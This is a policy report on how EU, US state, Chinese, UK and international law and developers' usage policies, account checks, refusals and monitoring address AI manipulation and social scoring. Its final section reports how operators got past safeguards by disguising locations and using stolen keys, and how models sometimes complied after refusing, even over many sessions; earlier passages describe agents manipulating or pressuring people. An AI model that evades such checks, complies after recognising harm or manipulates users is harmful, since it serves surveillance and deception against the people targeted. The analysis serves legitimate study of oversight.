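Ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it. The European Commission considers a system banned if it secretly reads customers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is not banned, because the benefit to their health outweighs the temporary discomfort.

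### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability people have because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system need not use a manipulative technique, but it must materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority does not have to show that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision, since the law assumes that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves.

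The social and economic category covers people in extreme poverty, ethnic and religious minorities, and migrants. It can also include temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt. The European Commission gives the example of an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. A system that disadvantages poor people by accident is not automatically prohibited, but it can be if the operator knows about the unlawful discrimination and the likely harm and does nothing.

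Point (b) does not cover loneliness or personal grievances, because anyone can experience them. This excludes much of what an agent would put in a profile. Marta sleeps badly and worries about her lease, but neither is a disability or a specific economic situation. An operator who exploits such weaknesses can still violate point (a), but the authority then has to prove more.

### Social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) has three conditions.

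1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
3. The score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

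Point (c) does not require significant harm, which makes it much easier to apply than the other two. Treating someone less favourably than others is enough, for example by selecting them for an extra inspection. Rewards can count too, because those who don't get them are worse off. A city that used AI to run a scheme like Bologna's therefore could not defend it by arguing that it punishes nobody.

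The ban applies equally to public authorities and private companies. These examples from the European Commission show how much depends on where the data come from:

| Area | Prohibited | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Raising life insurance premiums because of unrelated spending data from a bank | Raising a driver's premium for recorded speeding, in proportion to the risk |
| Credit | Deciding on a housing loan from unrelated personal characteristics | Scoring applicants on income, expenses and debts, in line with consumer law |
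| Benefits | Estimating fraud risk from behaviour on social platforms or a spouse's nationality | Estimating fraud risk from lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit |

Passengers' ratings of a driver are normally outside the ban because they only add up human opinions. Scores for companies, like those in Zhejiang, are also normally outside it, unless they are built from individuals' behaviour and directly affect those individuals. The period of time in the second condition is the period the data cover, so an agent that reads ten years of posts in a minute meets the condition. A single rating of one piece of behaviour may not meet it.

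The ban on social scoring can apply whenever the score plays a sufficiently important role in how a person is treated, even if it is not the only cause. An operator therefore cannot avoid the ban simply by having an official sign off on each decision. The ban can also apply when one organisation calculates the score and another uses it.

It is less clear which contexts are related. The Commission accepts that authorities may use data on people's behaviour in refugee camps to decide on their resettlement or employment, provided they follow migration law. But it says the ban may apply to a system that monitors a camp to predict who will abscond. An operator who describes a score's purpose broadly enough can make almost any data seem relevant. The best protection against this is the requirement that the provider and the user show, when an authority checks a system, that the data are relevant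 and the treatment is justified.

The cooperation score in Marta's town closely resembles a prohibited example in which a municipality rates residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits or increases surveillance over trivial misbehaviour. The council would probably violate point (c) as soon as it used the score to decide who gets a message from a false neighbour, because it has no legitimate reason to treat critics this way. Point (c) might therefore stop a campaign that point (a) would not.

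### Three agents compared

The differences between the bans are easier to see in three invented cases.

| Agent | Deciding condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A shopping assistant falsely tells customers that only two items are left | Significant harm under point (a) | Usually not prohibited |
| A municipal agent ranks benefit claimants by their social media posts and sends the lowest-ranked to investigators | Unrelated context under point (c) | Prohibited |
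| A companion app puts pressure on lonely adults to stay in the conversation | Significant harm under point (a) | Depends on evidence of lasting harm |

The shopping assistant is clearly deceptive, and it may well get people to buy a kettle they would not otherwise have bought. Each customer loses perhaps €30, so a million customers would lose €30 million. Authorities consider the number of people affected when they assess the harm, but the European Commission also requires the effect on each individual to be significant, so many small losses do not add up to a violation.

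The result changes if the assistant sells high-fee loans and concentrates on people already deep in debt. Point (b) then covers their vulnerability, and the financial harm can be significant. Jana, who is short of money, would have a much stronger case over an instalment plan than over the washing machine.

The municipal agent evaluates people's social behaviour over time and exposes them to investigation. The decisive fact is that holiday photos and political jokes come from a context unrelated to benefits. The same ranking could be lawful if the agent used only declared income and household size. The city could not defend itself by pointing out that most people it investigated kept their benefits, because the extra investigation is itself unfavourable treatment.

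Point (b) does not cover the companion app because loneliness is not a protected vulnerability. Under point (a), the pressure to stay could count as a manipulative technique, even if nobody intended the app to learn it. But the most effective farewell message tested by De Freitas and colleagues kept people for about a minute and a half, which is hardly significant harm. An authority would need evidence that users become dependent on the app or suffer serious psychological harm. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly, but nobody has yet published a long-term experiment that would establish whether the app causes such dependence or harm.

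If the users are under 18, point (b) applies because of their age. One of the Commission's examples is a system that simulates emotions and fosters an unhealthy attachment in children. A company that does not know its users' ages could therefore be offering a product that is legal for some of them and prohibited for others.

### What other EU laws add

The shopping assistant would still breach the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which protects consumers from misleading and aggressive sales methods and does not require significant harm. A practice need only be likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken. The directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it wouldn't help Marta against the council.

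The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would help her more. It requires a legal basis for processing personal data and gives extra protection to data about political opinions. The council's nightly profiling of 40,000 residents would probably be unlawful even before the agent sent any messages.

Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions, for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws, require safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, for example, people can ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

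In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the result. The ruling rejected an argument that scoring companies had been able to make for years, that they only supplied a number and their customers made the decisions. Had SafeRent scored Mary Louis in the EU, it could not have escaped Article 22 just because the landlord turned her down.

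The judgment does not cover every score. A decision can fall outside Article 22 if an official seriously examines the case. An extra inspection may also fall outside it, because it may not affect someone as much as a refused loan does. The Dutch court that stopped SyRI relied on the right to private life rather than Article 22.

Stricter rules apply to credit. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 bars lenders from using data from social networks to assess creditworthiness, which rules out the method Lenddo used. Górski notes that the directive also gives borrowers a right to a comprehensible explanation of an automated assessment, including its logic and effect on the decision.

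Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using dark patterns, which are interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It does not apply to practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers, or to chatbots that are not part of an online platform. Another regulation allows political advertisers to target people online only with data collected from them and with their explicit consent, and prohibits profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Someone running a covert campaign is unlikely to ask for consent, but authorities can enforce the rule if they identify the sponsor.

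On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in all member states, and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal deals with dark patterns and addictive design, so it could apply to companion apps whose effects are too small for the AI Act. But some of its restrictions would protect only minors, according to Ströbele Romero's *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (2026).

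In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but leave open whether it would protect consumers well in dealings with AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and both can change the text.

### Penalties and enforcement

A company that violates Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does so for the EU's own institutions. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the enforcement landscape "highly fragmented and decentralized". Anyone with reason to suspect a violation can complain to an authority, even if the system has not affected them.

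Public bodies may face much smaller fines. Each member state decides whether and how far its authorities can fine them, and the maximum for EU institutions is €1.5 million. Marta's council might therefore pay nothing, although an authority could still order it to stop using the system. Since governments and their agencies run many of the best-documented scoring systems, the largest fines may not apply to some of the most likely offenders.

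The provisions on fines date from August 2025, but according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules on enforcing the prohibitions apply from 2 August 2026. When the report came out in May 2026, member states were still designating their authorities. The report mentions no case under points (a) to (c). By December 2026, authorities had held their full powers for only four months, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that operators comply.

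There seem to be many incidents to investigate. The European Commission reviewed 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, using a database that relies mainly on media reports. About a fifth fell under Article 5 or came close enough to need checking. But many of the incidents happened outside Europe, and the short summaries often left out facts that an authority would need.

### National security and the delay for high-risk systems

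The AI Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it, so a private contractor working for an intelligence agency can also be exempt. A European intelligence service could use a platform like S2T's to profile activists without violating Article 5 if it used the platform only for national security. If the police used the same platform for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act would apply to that use.

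National governments largely define their own security interests, but the Court of Justice has held that invoking national security does not by itself free a state from EU law. The exemption therefore has limits, though a person who never learns that they have a file cannot ask a court to enforce those limits.

Many scoring systems that the ban does not cover are "high-risk" under the Act, including those that assess credit, eligibility for public benefits, or risk in life and health insurance. Their providers have to manage risks, check the quality of the data and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems like these, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. It has also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

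Until December 2027, a city can use relevant data to score benefit claimants without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, although the GDPR still applies. The Commission justified the delay by saying that technical standards and other support for companies were not ready. This is understandable, but the ban will apply for over a year without the rules meant to cover less extreme cases. Even after the delay, the requirements may not cover some scores. Organisations and companies that the Commission consulted pointed out that the high-risk list does not clearly include tenant screening, which is SafeRent's business.

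### Whether the Act suits agents

Lawmakers drafted the Act before agents were in wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and a neat division of responsibility between the companies involved. Agents fit these assumptions poorly because they adapt, use outside tools and act over long periods.

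Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop for a month. The shop lost money because Claude repeatedly sold goods below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked, so no single output caused the loss. Manipulation can work the same way if each message to Marta looks harmless and only the whole sequence changes what she does.

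In principle, the Act can deal with this. The European Commission counts cumulative effects on a person and expects operators to comply as long as a system is in use, so a company cannot rely on a test its agent passed before launch. But an authority would still have to find the sequence, and random checks can easily miss harm that reaches few users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional oversight does not give regulators the tools they need to supervise agents.

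A second difficulty is deciding who is responsible. One company developed the model behind the council's agent, a contractor added the tools and instructions, and the council chose the goal. Under the Act, a provider is someone who develops a system, or has one developed, and brings it to market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is someone who uses a system under their own authority. The council is a deployer, and could also be a provider if it put the agent into service under its own name.

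According to the Commission, providers and deployers each have their own duties. Providers are expected to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and deployers must not bypass them. A deployer also cannot use as an excuse that the provider's terms of use did not mention the problem. The council is therefore easy to hold responsible, because it chose the goal and used the score.

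It is harder to hold the model's developer responsible. The Commission accepts that the provider of a general-purpose system may not know how a customer uses it, and says that checks for misuse should not become general monitoring of customers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen these gaps in knowledge. The contractor may see the instructions but not the replies, while the developer sees fragments of both and doesn't know about Marta.

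The most serious weakness of the ban on manipulation is that it requires significant harm. An authority can act before anyone is hurt if such harm is reasonably likely, but it must show a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. That link is difficult to show when an agent writes a different message to each person and many other things influence what people do.

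There is a good argument for applying the threshold to commercial manipulation. Because fines can reach 7% of turnover, the ban should be narrow, and without the threshold a pushy sales chatbot could count as a prohibited system, even though consumer law can deal with it. The argument is weak for political manipulation, where the target is not a consumer and the harm may be that she stops speaking up.

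A respondent to the European Commission's consultation proposed closing part of this gap by banning AI-generated personas for political messaging. The ban would cover Marta's false neighbour and many of the fake accounts used in influence operations. The Commission concluded that the practice did not appear to meet the threshold for a prohibition. Most member states also saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, mainly because they had little experience with the existing bans.

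## What other laws prohibit and whom they do not reach

Outside the EU, rules on manipulation and scoring tend to cover only one kind of operator or product. If Marta's town were in Texas, state law would prohibit the council's cooperation score but not her landlord's use of the same score.

### Texas

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The chapter with its main rules, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), has separate bans on manipulation and social scoring.

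The manipulation ban applies to both companies and public bodies. It prohibits using AI in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. Deleting a complaint is none of these, so the ban does not cover the false neighbour's message. It also does not cover a system that learns harmful tactics from user ratings, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did, because nobody intended the result. An early version of the Texas bill would also have barred AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices to get around informed decisions, but the enacted text lacks that section.

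The scoring ban uses the EU's tests of unrelated context and disproportionate treatment. It applies only to state and local government, and it exempts universities and hospital districts. Unlike the EU's ban, it also covers scores that may infringe a constitutional or other legal right, which would help Marta, whose score fell because she criticised her council. The law requires intent here too, but apparently only the intent to assign a score, so the council could not defend itself by saying it meant no harm.

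Marta could complain on the attorney general's website, but she could not sue under the Act. The attorney general would have to give the council 60 days' notice, and the council would avoid any penalty if it fixed the violation in that time, documented the fix and changed its policies. Otherwise it would owe $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A defendant is not liable when another person misuses its system, which may protect the contractor who built the agent.

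### Companion chatbots in California and New York

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2026), bars companies from offering a companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing signs of suicide or self-harm. The companion must also tell users that it is an AI at the start of each session and every three hours, the Rockland County Business Journal reports.

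The California Legislature followed with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that chatbots used only for customer service are exempt. According to TechInformed, children get a reminder every three hours that they are talking to an AI, and users injured by a violation can sue.

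Neither law prohibits the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found on five companion apps, so a character can remind an adult that it is artificial and then beg them not to go. The laws are more useful against the Chinese studio that passed off AI characters as human on dating apps, because many of its users lived in the United States. A lawyer would only have to show that the characters were AI and that the apps had concealed this.

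In September 2026, California went further for minors with a law that limits how long they can talk to chatbots and requires operators to have safety plans (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Operators must also alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and can be liable if they fail to act.

An older California law applies to adults as well. Since 2019 it has prohibited using a bot that hides its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote in an election. This covers a bot that poses as a neighbour to campaign in a referendum, but probably not one that does so to persuade a tenant to withdraw a complaint.

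### Consumer protection and credit reporting

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a much older federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, even if the company didn't intend to. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can together count as substantial injury, whereas the EU's ban on manipulative AI doesn't allow them to be added up this way.

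In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort an AI system's answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. This might cover a company that secretly had its chatbot argue against users' political opinions, as Velez and colleagues did in their experiment. But the FTC can act only against businesses, so the ban on deception would not help Marta against her council.

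The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is the federal law that comes closest to regulating private scores. It covers firms that compile information about someone's credit, character or way of life and supply it to others for decisions about loans, jobs, insurance or housing. If a landlord rejects an applicant because of a report from one of these firms, the landlord has to say so and name the firm. The applicant can then see the file and dispute errors. The law also covers profiles assembled from the internet. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had sold such profiles to employers without following the Act.

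The right to dispute errors does little for someone with an accurate file and a badly designed score. Mary Louis objected mainly that her SafeRent score ignored her housing voucher, which is a complaint about the formula. The Act also mostly doesn't cover a company that scores its own customers from its own records, because the company isn't supplying a report to anyone else. Other laws still prohibit it from discriminating by race or sex when it lends.

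### Free speech in the United States

The US Constitution protects a good deal of manipulation. Political campaigns may frighten voters or make them feel guilty. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, because the government could not punish a lie just because it was false. A private group that invented a neighbour to argue for an incinerator could rely on that ruling, provided the neighbour did not defraud, threaten or defame anyone. False advertising has no such protection, so regulators have more power over shopping assistants than over political accounts.

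The council could not claim this protection, because the First Amendment protects people from the government. If a council pressures American residents for criticising it, they can sue for retaliation under federal civil rights law. Marta would have to prove that the council was responsible for the neighbour's message and that the message would deter an ordinary person from speaking.

Courts accept duties to disclose facts more readily than bans on speech. National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions* (2025) describes a New York rule requiring companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A federal judge rejected retailers' free-speech challenge to it in October 2025. Courts have ruled less often on bans that apply directly to what AI produces. xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that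 undress people in photographs, but according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), the judge refused to block the law mainly because the company had waited too long to sue. xAI has appealed.

### Federal attempts to override state law

President Trump has tried since December 2025 to replace state AI laws with one light national standard. His order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. As of late November 2026, none of the main attempts to override state law was a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Texas and California rules remained in force.

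The pressure has had some effect. xAI sued over Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and the federal government joined the case in April, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he attached a statement saying that state agencies are to protect their federal funding if federal law ever bars states from enforcing AI rules.

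Most of the rules on manipulation and scoring would probably survive the current proposals. Under Trump's order, the administration's own bill must not override state laws on child safety or on state governments' use of AI. These exceptions cover California's protections for minors and probably the Texas scoring ban, but not New York's notices for adults. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, is narrower. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that the bill would block new state duties for AI developers only on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate the companies and agencies that use AI. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules in those three areas.

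Supporters of a national standard reasonably complain that state laws conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of a trade association, points to states that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. But a national standard that overrode state bans on manipulation without replacing them would leave people less protected, which is why the privacy advocate Alan Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state laws.

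### China

China regulates manipulation by companies in more detail than the United States does. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, prohibit companies from designing algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, or using them to fake accounts, likes or comments. Companies must also let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people the right to have automated decisions that significantly affect them explained, and to refuse fully automated ones.

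In December 2025 the country's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and products designed to replace users' social contacts or make them dependent. It also required emotional companions to let users leave without obstruction. This rule fits the farewell messages tested by De Freitas and colleagues almost exactly. But the draft also called on providers to detect users' emotional states and dependence and intervene. To protect users, a company would therefore have to profile their weaknesses, and it could misuse that profile.

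These rules coexist with state scoring because they treat the state differently. The data law applies to government bodies, but they can process personal data without consent to carry out their legal duties, and they need not notify people if doing so would interfere with those duties. In Meritown, the city Liu and Rona-Tas describe, a regulation makes scoring residents an official task. Committee staff report much of the behaviour, so officials could also argue that the resulting decisions are not fully automated. If a government body breaks the data law, it is up to a higher government body or the data regulator to order a correction, and a resident who loses points for petitioning has no independent regulator to turn to.

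### The United Kingdom

British law has no general ban on manipulative AI or social scoring, so most protection comes from data-protection law. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has loosened the UK GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Organisations can now make significant decisions by automated means on most legal grounds if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rule still applies when an official merely clicks "approve".

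Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, including political opinions. A British council would usually need Marta's explicit consent, or both a law and a substantial public interest, before it could let an agent delay her housing repair because of her views on an incinerator. Sending her a message is less clearly a "significant decision", though the profile behind the message could still be unlawful. The data-protection regulator can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

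### International instruments

In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states, including China, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics which states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." The recommendation is not binding, so residents of Meritown cannot sue the city for ignoring it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it, but signing alone does not bind them to its duties. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, to take effect. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and lets each country choose how to deal with other companies. It requires countries to consider whether some uses of AI need a ban, but it does not ban social scoring. Countries need not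 apply it to activities that protect their national security.

The older European Convention on Human Rights, the basis of the SyRI ruling, is more useful to individuals. It binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe, and people can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights once they have exhausted the remedies available in their own country.

### Four users compared

Suppose four different operators ran the town's agent, one after another. The residents would receive the same messages from each, but their chances of stopping those messages would vary greatly depending on the operator.

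| Operator | Rules that might apply | Who could enforce them | What they would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | Laws on foreign interference and unregistered foreign agents | Prosecutors | That the accounts worked for that state |
| Domestic security service | Constitution, surveillance law, human rights law | Courts or a special tribunal | In the US, that the service targeted the person suing |
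| Contractor abroad | Texas Act, UK data protection, consumer law | Regulators and courts | Who ran the system and that it affected local residents |
| Company at home | Consumer protection, credit reporting, chatbot laws | Regulators and sometimes the victim | What the system did and, in Texas, what the company intended |

Even strict laws can achieve little against a foreign state. Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to misrepresent one's identity for a foreign power in order to interfere in British politics, with a sentence of up to 14 years. A false neighbour run from Tehran could therefore be criminal, while one run by a local developer might not be. But prosecutors need a suspect they can arrest and evidence they can show in court. In 2020 the US Justice Department dropped its case against a Russian company accused of financing a troll operation, partly because a trial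 could have revealed sensitive information. Victims who sue a foreign state must overcome state immunity. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a man's suit against Ethiopia over spyware, but in 2022 the High Court in London let a Saudi dissident sue Saudi Arabia.

Courts can hear cases against a domestic security service, but its targets rarely know they are being watched. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. The court had ruled in 1972 that people cannot sue merely because an army surveillance programme makes them afraid to speak. The chilling effects that Penney and Stoycheff measured would therefore not be enough for a lawsuit. Britain has a tribunal that hears complaints without requiring proof of surveillance,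 but a complainant who loses usually can't find out whether the service left them alone or watched them lawfully.

Contractors abroad are more legally exposed than the governments they work for. The Texas Act applies to anyone who makes a product that Texas residents use, according to Alston & Bird. A British tribunal ruled in October 2025 that UK data-protection law can apply to Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to foreign police forces. In the United States, NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, failed to claim its government customers' immunity, and in October 2025 a judge barred it from targeting WhatsApp. That case was about hacking, and WhatsApp had its own server records as evidence. A contractor who only reads public posts and sends messages leaves the victim with much less evidence. A judgment also has little effect if the contractor has no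 assets or customers in the country where it was issued.

Regulators can act most easily against domestic companies, because they can demand records and interview staff. With these companies, the obstacle is more often that the law permits the conduct. A Texas landlord can buy a cooperation score that the city is barred from calculating, and a companion app in New York can send pleading messages to a lonely adult after giving the required notice.

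All of these rules also depend on where the victim lives. The people the Chinese operator tried to recruit in Syria did not live in Texas or Britain, so neither law would have covered them even if investigators had identified the contractor.

### Whether to ban more

The case for broader bans rests on the gaps in these laws. Hardly any of them clearly prohibits an operator from frightening someone out of speaking, unless the operator is a government or the message amounts to a threat. Texas requires intent and the EU requires significant harm, and both are hard to prove when the operator holds the records. Violations of a ban on AI accounts that pose as humans would be simpler to prove, because an investigator would only need to show that the supposed person did not exist. Lawmakers could also extend the Texas ban on social scoring to companies, as the EU has done.

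Critics object that broad bans also catch useful services and lawful speech. An app that helps people quit smoking, for example, may use emotional pressure. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have kept companion chatbots from children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that it might unintentionally shut minors out of these tools altogether. His objection to the wording was fair, because almost any chatbot can produce a harmful answer at some point. The law he signed in 2026 instead regulates how operators must protect children.

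The objection about speech is more serious. The digital rights group EFF (2026) opposes the FTC's proposed statement because it would let a government agency judge which AI answers are accurate enough. A general ban on manipulation would call for even more subjective judgments, since officials would have to decide which appeals to fear or guilt are legitimate, including in messages that criticise them. A ban on false personas could also hurt dissidents who use AI to write under an invented name.

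These objections are much weaker against a ban that applies only to governments and their contractors. A council has no free-speech right to create fake neighbours, and it can argue for its incinerator under its own name. Requiring private operators to disclose that an account is automated, or that a seller pays the agent commissions, would restrict less speech than banning manipulation and would be more likely to survive in court in the United States. Neither the government ban nor the disclosure requirement would do much about a foreign state running an open-weight model on its own computers.

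## What developers and platforms can detect and block

A company can close an account in minutes without proving anything in court, so private safeguards sometimes stop misuse that the law addresses late or never. If the town council's contractor built its agent on a commercial model, it would have to accept a usage policy, open an account, get the model to do the work and avoid detection for as long as the agent ran. The false neighbours would also have to avoid being removed from a social network.

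### Usage policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, last revised in November 2026, prohibits rating people on their "trustworthiness or social behavior without notification or their consent". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban the "evaluation or classification of individuals based on their social behavior" and give social scoring and profiling as examples. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention social scoring, but it prohibits tracking people without their consent and making automated decisions without human supervision that materially harm someone's rights in areas such as housing or welfare.

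Anthropic also bans products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". The wording is close to that of the EU's AI Act, but it doesn't require significant harm. The false neighbour's message to Marta would therefore break Anthropic's rules even though the Act's ban on manipulation probably doesn't cover it. OpenAI forbids customers to "manipulate or deceive people" or exploit their vulnerabilities. Google's policy covers scams and "other deceptive actions", so it applies less clearly to a manipulative message that contains nothing false.

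Some rules deal with agents directly. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits mass surveillance across several websites "to send communications or engage in any form of targeted actions", which nearly describes the council's agent. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit campaign messages written for individual voters, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent".

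These policies are contracts, and the companies can make exceptions. Anthropic may agree on different limits with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. OpenAI lets police and security services use its models after a review. The wording of the policies can also be disputed. A city like Meritown could say it had notified its residents about their scores, although Anthropic's separate ban on tracking people would still apply. OpenAI's clause, read literally, covers a teacher's mark for class participation, so the company has to decide which ratings to act against.

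### Account checks

When someone registers, a developer can check their phone number, payment details and apparent location. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran. The Chinese operators whom OpenAI exposed in June 2026 and the Iranian propaganda bodies in Anthropic's report got around these blocks by disguising their locations.

Stolen access is even harder to recognise. One hacker in Anthropic's report spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a company, so the activity came from a legitimate customer's account. Resellers create a similar problem because the developer may see only the reseller, not the person using the model. OpenAI now requires companies to get approval before selling direct access to its models.

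Developers could demand identity documents from everyone, but this would expose dissidents and journalists who have good reasons to stay anonymous. It also would not stop the council's contractor, which is a registered business with a valid credit card.

### Refusals by the model

A model can refuse a request if it recognises the harm in what the user has written. The table shows how this worked in some operations that Anthropic disrupted.

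| Operation | What the model refused | What it still produced |
|---|---|---|
| Police academy student, China | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Guidance naming ten people for "control" |
| Two surveillance units, Iran | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Many of the surveillance tools |
| Malware developer, Iran | Nine of ten openly malicious requests | Parts of a phishing and spying toolkit |
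| Election platform, Malaysia | Several requests, some only in part | Software for targeting voters and running fake accounts |
| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants so that security forces would act against them | Loyalty contracts and a rubric for scoring staff |
| Recruitment of informants, Syria | Covert interrogation and large-scale creation of personas | Profiles, approachability scores and messages |

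The model was best at refusing misuse when a request stated its purpose. Some refusals did not last, and in one of the Chinese police cases the model complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. It complied with requests for software more often than with requests to profile someone. A screen that displays a person's file looks much the same to a programmer whether it is for a clinic or a secret police force, so a model that refused to build such screens could not help the clinic either.

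A model also can't detect from the text of a political comment that it will be posted under a false identity. OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, but they wrote comments for the same operators about data centres raising electricity prices. Many Americans hold that opinion, and nothing in it is abusive. The deception was that people in China posted the comments while posing as Americans.

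These case studies don't provide an overall refusal rate, because users who give up after the first refusal are unlikely to appear in them. The figure of nine refusals out of ten comes from a single campaign, and Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent later in that campaign.

### Monitoring across sessions

A developer can find patterns that no single conversation reveals. One operator linked to the United Arab Emirates loaded the same instruction file in hundreds of sessions, and the Kenyan operator always asked for exactly fifty posts. Iranian operators who had hidden their location at registration later mentioned their cities, institutions and job titles in prompts. Anthropic points out that social networks usually notice an operation after its posts are already circulating, while a model developer may see the planning.

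Monitoring can still be slow. The operator with the instruction file completed those hundreds of sessions before losing the account. In other cases the first lead came from outside. For example, the research project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about the radio station. The company also cannot see what happens to a text after it leaves its service. It could see the agent draft a message to Marta, but not whether she received it or deleted her complaints.

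Detection systems also rate people, and they make the same kinds of mistake as other rating systems. Suppose ten accounts in a million run influence operations and a detector wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand. It will flag about 1,000 innocent accounts, a hundred for every real operator. Some of those innocent accounts will probably belong to journalists and researchers who paste propaganda into a model to analyse it. Anthropic's policy permits such work, but a detector has to distinguish it from propagandists' own drafts.

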